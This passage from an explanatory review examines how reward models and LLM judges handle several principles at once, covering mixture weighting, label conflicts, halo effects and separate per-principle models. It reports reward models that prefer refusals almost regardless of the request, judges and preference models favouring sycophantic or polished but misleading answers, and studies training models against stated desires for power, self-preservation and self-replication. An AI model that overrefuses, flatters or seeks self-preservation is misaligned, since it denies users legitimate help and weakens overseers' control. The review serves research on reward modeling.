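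In translation experiments, Xin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several similar methods with plain mixing at a range of fixed weights. None of the special methods gave a better trade-off between French and Chinese than plain mixing with well-chosen weights. In most runs, the methods' task weights barely changed during training. When French was paired with Romanian, which has far less data, a 30–70 mixture gave the best test results on both languages, while the special methods settled near equal weights and did worse.

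The special methods also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5, because they compute a separate gradient for each task. Xin and colleagues found that a model with four times as many layers trained at about the same speed with plain mixing and improved the results for both languages.

Later work mostly agrees. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large studies in which plain weighting matched or beat the special methods. In theory, fixed weights can miss some of the best trade-offs when the losses are not convex, as in neural networks, but *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) did not find this a problem in practice. The main drawback of fixed weights is that finding good ones usually takes several training runs.

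Two studies from 2026 report gains from applying gradient methods separately to each part of a model. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned four models in eight languages and gained 0.8 to 1.8 points over mixing with equal shares. Cai and colleagues gained an average of 4.3 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 4.5 with Qwen2.5-7B over ordinary mixing of mathematics, chat and instruction following. Unlike mixture weights, these methods can favor one task in the early layers and another in the later ones. But Hoang and colleagues didn't compare their method with tuned mixture weights, which might achieve some of the same gain with less compute.

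### Separating tasks inside the model

Another remedy is to give tasks their own parameters, most simply a separate adapter for each task. Adapters for groups of similar tasks keep some of the benefit of pooling. Khan found much smaller gains on eight standard language tasks than in the emotion experiment. With a total rank of 8, one shared adapter averaged 0.712, separate adapters 0.720 and grouped adapters 0.723. At rank 32, separate adapters did best, with 0.727.

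Wang and colleagues divided the model by ability instead of by task. They reasoned that if many tasks use the same parameters, isolating each task is impossible, but each task might be a combination of a few basic abilities. Their method, BADIT, works in three steps:

1. It splits a matrix of parameters in each layer into eight small adapters, which contain the matrix's most important components, and a remainder that stays frozen.
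2. For each fragment of text, a small network chooses four of the eight adapters.
3. During training, the method keeps regrouping the pieces of the adapters so that the gradients of different adapters stay close to right angles.

The study compared joint training with training on each task alone, using six models and 15 tasks with at most 1,000 examples per task. The scores mostly measure word overlap with a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

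| Model | Joint minus single-task, plain adapter | Joint minus single-task, BADIT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.66 | +0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.24 | +0.91 |
| Llama3-8B | −1.02 | +0.79 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.23 | +0.61 |
| Gemma2-9B | −1.35 | +0.54 |
| Gemma2-2B | −1.30 | +0.70 |

BADIT turned a small average loss in comparison (b) into a small average gain for every model. Each column uses its own single-task baseline, but the published scores imply that BADIT's joint models also matched single-task models with plain adapters for Qwen3-8B and beat them by 0.6 to 1.2 points for the other five. Training took about 60% longer than with a plain adapter. Some individual tasks could still have got worse, and nobody knows whether the abilities behind twelve principles would separate as well as those behind summarization and question answering.

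The losses with plain adapters also show that the lesson from pooling has limits. Mixing should have helped because these tasks had very few examples, but they ranged from classifying emotions to writing dialogue and may have been too different to help one another.

### Why larger models usually suffer less

A larger model can more easily learn one task without disturbing another, because it has more capacity for each task and more dimensions in which their gradients can differ. Two random directions in a space with $N$ dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.7 for two parameters and 0.001 for a million. Gradients aren't random, since related tasks depend on the same features, but the extra dimensions still make interference easier to avoid.

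A larger pretrained model may also need to change less to learn a new task. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed attention patterns, which determine how a model combines information from different words, much less in Llama-2-7B than in Llama-3.2-1B.

Older experiments in speech and translation fit this explanation. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's Whisper, small models trained jointly on many languages and tasks did worse on English than English-only models trained with the same amount of computation, but the largest jointly trained models did better. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) reports that a large model's loss on one language pair improved by over 10% even when the training data contained 32 times as much text for other pairs.

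But making a model larger doesn't reliably remove interference. In the table for BADIT, the larger model in each family lost slightly more from joint training with a plain adapter, though the differences could be due to chance. In the neuroscience experiments, critiques harmed performance on multi-hop questions about equally at every model size. Models of the same size can also differ greatly. Hoang and colleagues found that gradients for different languages often conflicted in Llama-3-8B but mostly agreed in Qwen3-8B, which was already better at those languages before fine-tuning.

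Making an unconditioned reward model larger can't help when its principles give conflicting labels to a pair of answers, because the larger model only learns the same compromise between those labels more exactly.

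## How a principle differs from a task

Language tasks rarely give conflicting labels to the same input. The datasets in the FLAN collections mostly look different from one another, so a model could often guess the task without an instruction. For example, a film review looks nothing like a pair of sentences in which one may follow from the other. Two tasks occasionally share an input, as when a model must summarize a news article in one example and translate it in another. Principles normally share inputs. The honesty team applies all twelve principles to the same question and the same two answers, and two principles can require opposite labels.

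### The cost of conflicting labels

Suppose a team pools labels for empathy and honesty without recording which principle each label is for. Of these labels, 60% are for empathy and 40% are for honesty. The two principles call for different labels on 30% of pairs, the annotators make no mistakes, and the prompt doesn't indicate which principle applies.

On a conflicting pair, let $d$ be the score of the more empathetic answer minus the score of the more honest one. The average loss is

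$$L(d) = -0.6 \log \sigma(d) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-d).$$

The slope of the loss is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$, so the loss is smallest when the probability of empathy's choice is $\sigma(d) = 0.6$. The score gap is then $d = \ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, which is small but favors empathy on every conflicting pair.

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Correct by empathy | Correct by honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
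| Principles agree | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Principles conflict | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All pairs | 100% | 100% | 70% |

Accuracy on honesty cannot exceed 70%, however much data the team adds. A pooled test set would hide this problem, because the model would still match $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 88\%$ of the pooled labels.

Changing the mixture weights doesn't remove the limit. If honesty supplied 60% of the labels, accuracy on empathy would be stuck at 70% instead. Any model that ranks each pair only one way agrees with exactly one of the two principles on each conflicting pair, so its two accuracies add up to at most 170%.

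The limit disappears for a conditioned reward model, because its input includes the principle. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tests this on pairs of answers that two criteria always rank in opposite order. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favors the answer with nutritional and historical facts, and the other favors the answer about the effect on the food industry. Without the criterion, nine models scored 49% to 52%. With it, eight scored 68% to 93%, and the ninth, which Pitis and colleagues had fine-tuned on similar pairs, scored 98.5%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the pairs to be easy once the criterion is known, so scores on real principles would probably be lower.

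The limit also disappears if the model can infer the principle from the prompt. If all the honesty labels are for factual questions and all the empathy labels are for personal messages, the model can learn one standard for each kind of prompt and do well on both. But it would still judge a personal message by empathy when the team wanted it judged for honesty. The honesty team can't count on the prompt to identify the principle anyway, because each of its pairs can carry labels for all twelve principles.

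### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. The principle behind a label is one example. Others are the annotator's identity and mood, and facts that only the annotator knows.

Ordinary training on comparisons provably combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called Borda count. Under this rule, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it.

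The weak business plan from earlier could get three answers. A praises the plan, B kindly explains its risks, and C says only that it will fail. The ranking for empathy is A, B, C. For honesty it is B, C, A, since B is the most informative and A is misleading. If 60% of the labels come from empathy, training works like an election in which six voters rank the answers by empathy and four by honesty.

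| Answer | Points from empathy | Points from honesty | Total | Share of the 20 possible points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: praises the plan | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0.6 |
| B: kindly explains the risks | 6 | 8 | 14 | 0.7 |
| C: says it will fail | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |

The last column is also the average probability that the answer is labeled better than one of the other two. B wins, even though A is labeled better in 60% of the direct comparisons between A and B. B's fitted score is about 0.3 points higher than A's.

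This happens because each answer gets a single score that has to fit all its comparisons. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and an answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins. B has the most wins because it beats C under both principles, so it gets the highest score. When the same answers appear in several comparisons, the model may therefore rank some pairs according to the principle that has fewer labels on them, but it still can't satisfy both principles.

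The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the model can give any answer any score. Real datasets often have only two answers per prompt, so Borda count is only a rough guide to what a reward model will learn.

Borda count also ignores how strongly a principle favors an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a few users badly need the information. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, although mentioning it would do more good on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. For the honesty team, this means a label against a dangerous falsehood counts no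 more than a label against a slightly cold phrase.

### An experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested the models on helpfulness and on jailbreak prompts, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each jailbreak prompt came with one safe answer and one harmful one.

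| Labels used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves did worse on each principle than that principle's specialist. On helpfulness, it scored 4.4 points lower (comparison (b)). The loss may be this small because the prompt often reveals which principle applies. Many prompts in the harmlessness half are openly harmful requests, so the model can learn to judge them by harmlessness. Jailbreak prompts disguise the harmful request, which weakens this clue.

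As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests the labels depend on something missing from the input. In one version, the visible input explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone, 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the combined data. A developer could use a drop like this to detect mixed criteria that nobody recorded.

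Developers can also use the range to be cautious. In another version, judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. This suits a developer who wants answers that do reasonably well by every principle, but not one who wants to judge by honesty alone, because the range doesn't show which score belongs to which principle.

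Pitis and colleagues make a similar objection and recommend stating the context. They show that a reward model's error is at most its error when given the right criterion plus the change in its verdict caused by guessing the wrong criterion. A team that always knows which principle it wants can remove the second term by writing the principle in the input.

But writing it down may not remove all the hidden context. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that when several legitimate criteria conflict, the same annotator may weigh them differently at different times. This can happen within a single principle. If "honesty" covers both accuracy and openness about doubt, an annotator might favor a precise answer one day and a more hedged one the next. The team would then need to define the principle more exactly or split it in two.

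### Principles that nearly always agree

Principles that rarely conflict cause a different problem. Suppose the honest answer is also the better answer overall in 90% of pairs. These two invented reward models have the same accuracy on honesty:

| Model | Agreeing pairs (90%) | Conflicting pairs (10%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only overall quality | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Judges honesty, with some mistakes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

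The first model has learned nothing specific to honesty. Only the pairs on which the criteria disagree can expose it.

People show a similar pattern that psychologists call the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone or something influences ratings of its separate qualities. For example, a teacher who likes an essay may give it a high mark for spelling without checking the spelling. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites studies of the effect in human raters from as early as 1920.

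Pitis and colleagues found that the judge model Prometheus-2 scored almost the same on Preference Bench with or without the written criterion that accompanies each pair of answers (95.1% and 95.0%). When they replaced the criterion with an instruction to give poor answers higher ratings, Prometheus-2 still chose the answer labeled as better in 71% of pairs, while GPT-4 Turbo did so in 31%. Prometheus-2 had trained on similar data, so its 95% score is weak evidence that it can apply a criterion.

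Scores on different criteria can also rise and fall together without a halo effect, because a careful writer tends to be accurate, clear and complete. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), the scores on five criteria correlated at 0.45 or more across 210 reports by AI agents, yet each criterion added information to the decision to accept or reject a report. To find a halo effect, researchers need to separate real links between qualities from links that the judge adds.

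### Whether judges keep criteria apart

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between the scores was above 0.93. The judges had instructions not to mix criteria, but they scored all five in one response. The high correlations suggest that the judges barely distinguished the criteria, but they don't prove it, because the study didn't compare the scores with separate human ratings of the same answers.

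*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) made that comparison for essays. It measured halo as the correlation that remains between a rater's scores on different criteria after a statistical model accounts for essay quality and the rater's strictness. On the first of two sets of English essays, the LLM judges' median halo was 0.19, while two trained human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second set, the judges' median was 0.37, while two trained human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. No judge had more halo than the human rater with the most.

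An earlier comparison in the same study gave the opposite result, using different essays for judges and humans. Sunkavalli added the second comparison after seeing the first and considers the question unresolved. The study at least gives no good evidence that current judges are worse than people in this respect.

Scoring each criterion in a separate request cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 for six inexpensive judges grading Portuguese exam essays. The gain in agreement with human ratings may be smaller. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tried both methods with two older judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. On five criteria for one set of essays, separate requests gave better agreement in eight of ten cases, but never by more than 0.05 on Kendall's tau.

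*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) focuses on pairs of answers on which the criteria conflict, which none of these essay studies does. It tests judges that evaluate answers about images. Human experts compared the answers on up to five criteria and found 782 conflicts, such as one answer being more logical while the other contained fewer invented details. The researchers then asked 25 models about one criterion at a time and counted how often a model got both sides of a conflict right. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and a judge that gave the same overall verdict for every criterion would never succeed.

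GPT-4o had the best rate on open-ended questions, 44.9%, and o4-mini had the best on reasoning problems, 65.8%. Ordinary mistakes can also produce low rates, so these rates alone don't show a halo effect. On reasoning problems, o4-mini judged 80.9% of single criteria correctly. If its mistakes on the two sides of a conflict were independent, it would get both right about $0.809^2 = 65\%$ of the time, which is very close to its actual 65.8%.

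UnifiedReward, a smaller model fine-tuned as a judge, shows a clearer halo effect. On open-ended questions, it was right about single criteria 55.2% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would get both criteria right in about 30% of the cases where two criteria conflict. It did so in only 8.4%, well below random guessing, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built on, scored 17.3%. On reasoning problems, all three judges built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse on conflicts than the original, with 13.2%, 16.4% and 24.6% against 25.6%. Xiong and colleagues attribute such failures to training on overall preferences with little variety in the instructions. Newer judges may do better, and the test is deliberately hard, because the researchers removed pairs on which three strong models agreed about overall quality.

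*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) shows how training on overall labels can weaken judgments on single criteria. The experiment trained judges that list criteria, give a verdict on each, and then choose the better answer. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded only the final choice. In another, it also rewarded verdicts that matched those of a second model, which saw only one criterion at a time. This version also used model rubrics to teach the judge which criteria to consider.

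| Training | Accuracy of the final choice | Accuracy on single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Reward for the final choice | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Criteria supervised as well | 76.7% | 65.8% |

When the judge was rewarded only for its final choice, it got better at picking the winner and worse at explaining why that answer won. Chen and colleagues suggest that it learned to pick a winner first and then make its separate verdicts fit that choice. A language model helped turn human feedback into the reference verdicts, so the exact figures depend partly on that model. The experiment still gives the honesty team a reason to distrust an overall accuracy score, because the score can rise while the judge gets worse at applying the criterion the team needs.

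### When a principle counts as a task

In the FLAN experiments, the input and instruction together usually determined what counted as a correct output. Judging by a principle is a task in this sense, as premise 2 requires, if the model's input shows which principle applies and annotators apply that principle consistently. A conditioned reward model can meet both requirements. An unconditioned one meets the first only if the prompts themselves show which principle applies. They can't do so when twelve principles are applied to the same pairs, so premise 2 is false for an unconditioned model in that case.

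Stating the principle makes the task well defined, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the task. If honesty and overall quality agree on 95% of the training pairs, a model that ignores the written principle loses at most five points of accuracy. Nearly all the training signal for using the principle comes from the other 5% of pairs. Negative principles like those in *SALMON* add more such pairs.

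Factuality labels can stand in for honesty labels mainly on pairs where the two principles agree, and a separate honesty judge is worth building for the pairs where they disagree.

Before training anything, the honesty team can take pairs labeled for several principles and count how often the honesty label differs from the majority of the other labels. After training, it should report accuracy separately for the pairs where they differ. If 10% of 1,000 test pairs conflict, that accuracy is based on only 100 pairs and has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the team may need to collect more conflicting pairs.

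It could also create test pairs by editing an answer so that only its honesty changes, for example by replacing a true figure with a false one while keeping the tone and length the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues for tests of this kind, in which a valid judge must change its verdict when the judged quality changes. The paper also found that rules that ignore that quality could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, so agreement with existing labels is weak evidence that a judge applies the right principle.

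## Preference models trained on several principles at once

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported the first detailed tests of an unconditioned reward model in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which came shortly before *Constitutional AI* and shared many of its researchers. They collected human comparisons for two principles. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful answers, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of the two. Training then treated the less harmful answer as the better one.

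### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues trained preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their training mixtures ranged from 100% helpfulness comparisons to 100% harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%, and each contained 42,000 comparisons.

A model trained on only one principle scored far below 50% on the other. This is a type (a) result, with guessing as the baseline. If the two principles were unrelated, the score would have been close to 50%. The much lower score means that the model learned something relevant to the other principle but applied it in reverse. For example, a model trained only on helpfulness prefers the answer that explains how to rob the bank.

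Models trained on both principles did much better overall than models trained on only one. This is comparison (c), because each added harmlessness example replaced a helpfulness one. Larger models depended less on the exact mixture. Their average accuracy over the two principles rose steeply once the mixture included a little of the second principle, then stayed nearly flat. Smaller models improved more gradually and had a clearer peak in the middle of the range.

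Bai and colleagues suggest that the models learn to recognize the kind of conversation and then apply the matching standard. Larger models may be better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones. If so, their success depends on prompts that show which principle applies, and the honesty team's prompts don't show this.

A second experiment kept all the data and changed the weight $\lambda$ of the harmlessness loss:

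$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}.$$

Raising $\lambda$, the weight on harmlessness comparisons, from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. Average accuracy over the two principles was higher with a weight of 2 or 3 than with 1. The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, so a weight of about 2.2 would have given the two principles equal influence.

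The weighting experiment fits none of the four comparisons because every model in it trained on both principles. It shows that a large model performs only slightly worse when the weights are poorly chosen, but the 1.5% does not measure how much worse a joint model performs than a specialist.

Mixing also affected calibration. If a model is well calibrated, an answer that scores two points higher than another should be preferred 88% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, while models trained on both principles were slightly underconfident, meaning the gaps between their scores were too small.

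### Why adding summarization did no harm

Bai and colleagues also used a public dataset of human comparisons between summaries, rewriting each example as a conversation in which the user asks for a summary of an article. They trained one model on these comparisons, another on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a third on both datasets. Among large models, the third did as well on each dataset as the model trained on that dataset alone, so mixing the datasets neither helped nor hurt. This experiment is closest to comparison (b), with helpfulness and harmlessness counted together as one task.

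The two experiments differ in whether the principles conflict on similar inputs. When a user asks how to get into a neighbor's wifi, the most helpful answer is to give instructions and the least harmful is to refuse. A request for a summary rarely creates such a conflict, because a good summary is also a helpful answer. The request's fixed wording also indicates which standard to apply.

Bai and colleagues collected labels in a way that made the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness worse. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful answer, so the data showed what to avoid but seldom what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like. A chatbot could score well on such requests with a flat refusal. Some early chatbots trained on these scores recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues proposed having crowdworkers pick the best answer instead, such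 as one that explains why the request is harmful. A team can therefore reduce some conflicts by defining a principle differently, without changing the model.

A developer can measure the conflict between two aims by training a reward model for each and counting how often both models prefer the same answer in a pair. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) did this for several pairs of aims. The reward models for dialogue systematically disagreed, while those for two aims in summarization agreed on about half of the pairs, the rate expected for unrelated aims.

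Two unrelated aims can still cause trouble if the team applies both to the same answers, because they will then favor different answers in about half of the pairs. Adding summarization did no harm in 2022, partly because its labels came with their own prompts, whereas the honesty team labels the same pairs under all twelve principles.

It is also hard to guess which principles conflict with honesty. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) trained chatbots directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Training for helpfulness improved honesty and harmlessness as well, but training for honesty and training for harmlessness weakened each other.

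The 2022 data also shows that honesty can suffer when it shares a label with another principle. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. On a separate set of test questions, the largest preference model was confidently wrong three times. Each time, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

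### A repeat on the same data in 2026

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained specialists and mixed models on the public version of this dataset. They used two model families, with three sizes of each, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for 54 reward models. The mixed models were trained on all the data the two specialists used, so this is comparison (b). The table gives each model's validation accuracy on the principle or principles it was trained on.

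| Starting model | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Mixed model, both principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 |

In every row, the mixed model scored lower than both specialists, so it must have lost accuracy on at least one principle. In the SmolLM2 family, the gap between the mixed model and the average of the two specialists shrank from 6.0 points to 4.0 and then to 1.0 as the models grew. The GPT-2 family showed no such trend, although the results for its largest mixed model varied a lot between runs. The SmolLM2 results fit the 2022 finding that larger models handle the mixture better. But the largest model here has only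 1.7 billion parameters, and Siththaranjan and colleagues found a 4.4-point loss on helpfulness from the same kind of mixing.

Tanwar and Atanasova also ran public tests in which a reward model chooses between a refusal and an answer to the request. The table gives average accuracy over all six starting models.

| Requests | Harmlessness specialist | Helpfulness specialist | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
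| Dangerous, should refuse | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 |
| Unsafe, should refuse (XSTest) | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| Safe but alarming, should answer (XSTest) | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |

The specialists were again far below chance on the tests that didn't suit their training. The harmlessness specialist preferred a refusal almost regardless of the request, and the helpfulness specialist almost always preferred an answer. Only the mixed model did better than chance on both halves of XSTest. A developer who wants one sensible overall verdict can therefore gain from mixing, even though each specialist is more accurate on its own principle.

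To find the cause of the losses, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of each specialist's neurons that were most active on its own data. The two specialists' sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons found in only one set lowered it by at most 1.2 points, though these groups were smaller.

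They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. On harmlessness tests, one specialist's activity usually raised accuracy while the other's lowered it, whereas copying random neurons usually changed accuracy in the same direction for both specialists. Helpfulness tests showed almost no pattern. This supports the explanation that tasks interfere through shared components, but mainly for harmlessness.

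*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each with some data from outside its own principle. The safety model's training mixture was 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data was especially useful for comparing two answers that were both safe.

The honesty team could copy this recipe, but it might not want the result. Meta benefited from a safety model that could pick the better of two safe answers, but an honesty model that scores the more helpful of two equally honest answers higher is using a criterion the team wanted to leave out.

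Joint training has also worked about as well as separate training for some judges. *MENLO* (2025) trained versions of Qwen3-4B to rate answers in many languages, either on all dimensions of quality together or on one at a time. The joint judge was about as good as the separate ones except on localized factuality, where its performance sometimes got worse. Training on that dimension alone raised the score by only 0.6 points from a low 22.5, so neither method taught the skill well. The exception is still a warning for a team that cares about honesty, because it concerned facts.

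### Sampling among similar principles

Some developers use several principles to describe one aim. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues drew one of sixteen harmlessness principles at random for each label. Their qualitative impression was that this made the preference model more robust than using the same principle for every label. They did measure the effect of the number of principles in a different step, in which a chatbot rewrites its own harmful answers, and found that more principles did not noticeably improve the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers.

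Sampling one principle for each pair of answers trains the preference model toward the average label across principles. The labels are probabilities from the language model that compares the two answers. Suppose four principles give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. As with pooled labels from conflicting principles, the loss is smallest when the preference model gives A the average probability, 0.7. Labeling every pair under all four principles would give the same target with less noise, but it would take four times as many labels.

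If the four principles are different wordings of one idea, averaging cancels some of the mistakes that each wording causes. But if they are distinct principles like honesty, empathy, brevity and detail, averaging removes the differences that the honesty team needs.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained one preference model to discourage five traits in chatbots: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having an identity. For each trait they generated nearly 20,000 questions and wrote four principles. They drew one of the trait's four principles at random to label each pair of answers.

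This design avoids much of the conflict that an unconditioned model faces. Questions about power received labels only for power, so the model could usually infer the relevant principles from the question. The five traits are also compatible, since a modest and cautious answer tends to do well on all of them. However, the principles within the identity trait conflicted somewhat, because one favored "greater belief in the continuity of identity" and another favored answers that avoid implying a persistent identity.

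Kundu and colleagues tested the models on nine sets of questions about these and closely related traits. In most sets, the model had to prefer "no" to "yes" when asked whether it would say something like "I ought to shape the political world to serve my goals". Trained on the same data, models with 6.4 to 52 billion parameters did poorly on most traits, while the 175-billion-parameter model did much better. The 52-billion-parameter model already did reasonably well on survival, risk and power.

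The jump also depended on which chatbot wrote the training answers. It was large with a 6.4-billion-parameter chatbot and absent with a 175-billion-parameter one, because models trained on the larger chatbot's answers never did very well. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the smaller chatbot's answers differed more in meaning, which would make the labels more informative. The jump therefore doesn't establish a fixed model size needed to learn five principles, and the models date from 2023.

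The 175-billion-parameter model recognized the traits much better than preference models trained on human labels for helpfulness, or for helpfulness and harmlessness. But the main comparisons don't include a model trained on a single trait. They show that one model can learn five compatible traits, but not whether training on the other four helped or hurt how well it recognized power-seeking.

Kundu and colleagues also tested whether a general aim could replace the specific principles. They wrote nine principles about doing what is best for humanity and used them to relabel the same questions and answers, so any difference between the resulting model and the trait model must come from the principles. At 175 billion parameters, the general principles worked almost as well as the specific ones on some traits, but on identity the model was right only about 60% of the time. At smaller sizes,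 the general principles hardly worked for the traits.

Kundu and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary harmlessness, which they measured on 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed. Larger trait models became less accurate on these comparisons as they learned the five traits. The largest still beat the model trained only on helpfulness, but did notably worse than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models trained on the general principles beat every trait model.

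A model can get better at the principles in its training data while getting worse at a related principle that the data doesn't cover. The honesty team should not assume that a model trained on factuality and sycophancy will judge honesty well, even if it is large and does very well on those two.

### One reward model per principle

Williams trained a separate preference model for each principle, on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, then combined their scores. The starting models ranged from GPT-2 medium to Llama-2-7B. Williams compared this approach with a standard preference model trained on labels from randomly drawn principles, as in *Constitutional AI*.

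Besides the weighted sum, the median and the minimum, Williams tried four other ways to combine the scores:

- an average that gives the lowest scores the most weight;
- the score a third of the way up from the lowest;
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models;
- the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the root.

Some of these rules, such as taking the minimum, need more care than a weighted sum. A preference model's scores have no natural zero, so adding 2 to every honesty score doesn't change how the honesty model ranks responses. In this invented example, however, it reverses which response has the higher minimum score.

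| Answer | Honesty | Empathy | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, with 2 added to honesty | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 2, with 2 added to honesty | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Answer 2 has the higher sum both times, but answer 1 has the higher minimum the first time and answer 2 has it the second time. A developer who wants to use the minimum should first put the models on a common scale, for example by subtracting each model's average score on a fixed set of answers.

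In Williams's tests, all the rules that could be tested on predicting human preferences did about equally well, and better than the single standard model. The median and the minimum used no fitted weights but did as well as the weighted sum, whose weights Williams had fitted to human preferences. Crowdworkers also clearly preferred a Llama-2-7B chatbot trained with the combined scores to one trained with the standard model. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, this advantage shrank as the models grew, and Williams warns that it may be smaller still for the most advanced models.

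Some of the gain might come simply from having many models, since averaging imperfect models often cancels some of their errors. To test this, Williams trained twelve preference models in the standard way and combined their scores by the same rules. If separating the principles helps, the twelve separate models should beat these twelve standard ones. Williams plots the result, but in the text compares the separate models only with the single standard model. In that comparison, the separate models also have far more labels, because every pair gets one label per principle instead of one in total.

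Another experiment removed principles one at a time, starting with the one with the smallest weight, and the combined models became worse at predicting human preferences. Because the order of removal was fixed, the effect of having fewer principles can't be separated from the value of the particular principles removed, as with the curves for language tasks. The experiment also doesn't test transfer, because each model trained on only one principle. It shows that more principles help to predict an overall preference, which is not what the honesty team wants to predict.

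Separate models do make it easier to correct a bad criterion. Sycophancy was the first principle Williams removed and the only one with a negative weight, meaning that people tended to prefer the more sycophantic answer. A developer can set that weight to zero without collecting new labels or retraining, though agreement with the human preferences falls slightly. A pooled model mixes the preference for flattery with all the others, so it has no separate weight to set to zero.

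Developers still use this approach. *LexReward* (2026) trained three reward models for Chinese legal answers from the same starting model, one for each dimension of quality. It then merged them by combining their parameter changes, producing one reward model that takes a third of the computation of running all three. A team that needs only the honesty score can run the honesty model alone, so it has no reason to merge.

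## Reward models that are told which principle to apply

The analogy with instruction tuning is strongest for conditioned reward models, because the written principle serves the same purpose as FLAN's written instruction. But to support the argument's conclusion, a study has to compare such a model with a specialist trained on a single principle. Most experiments have tested easier things, such as whether changing the principle changes the model's output.

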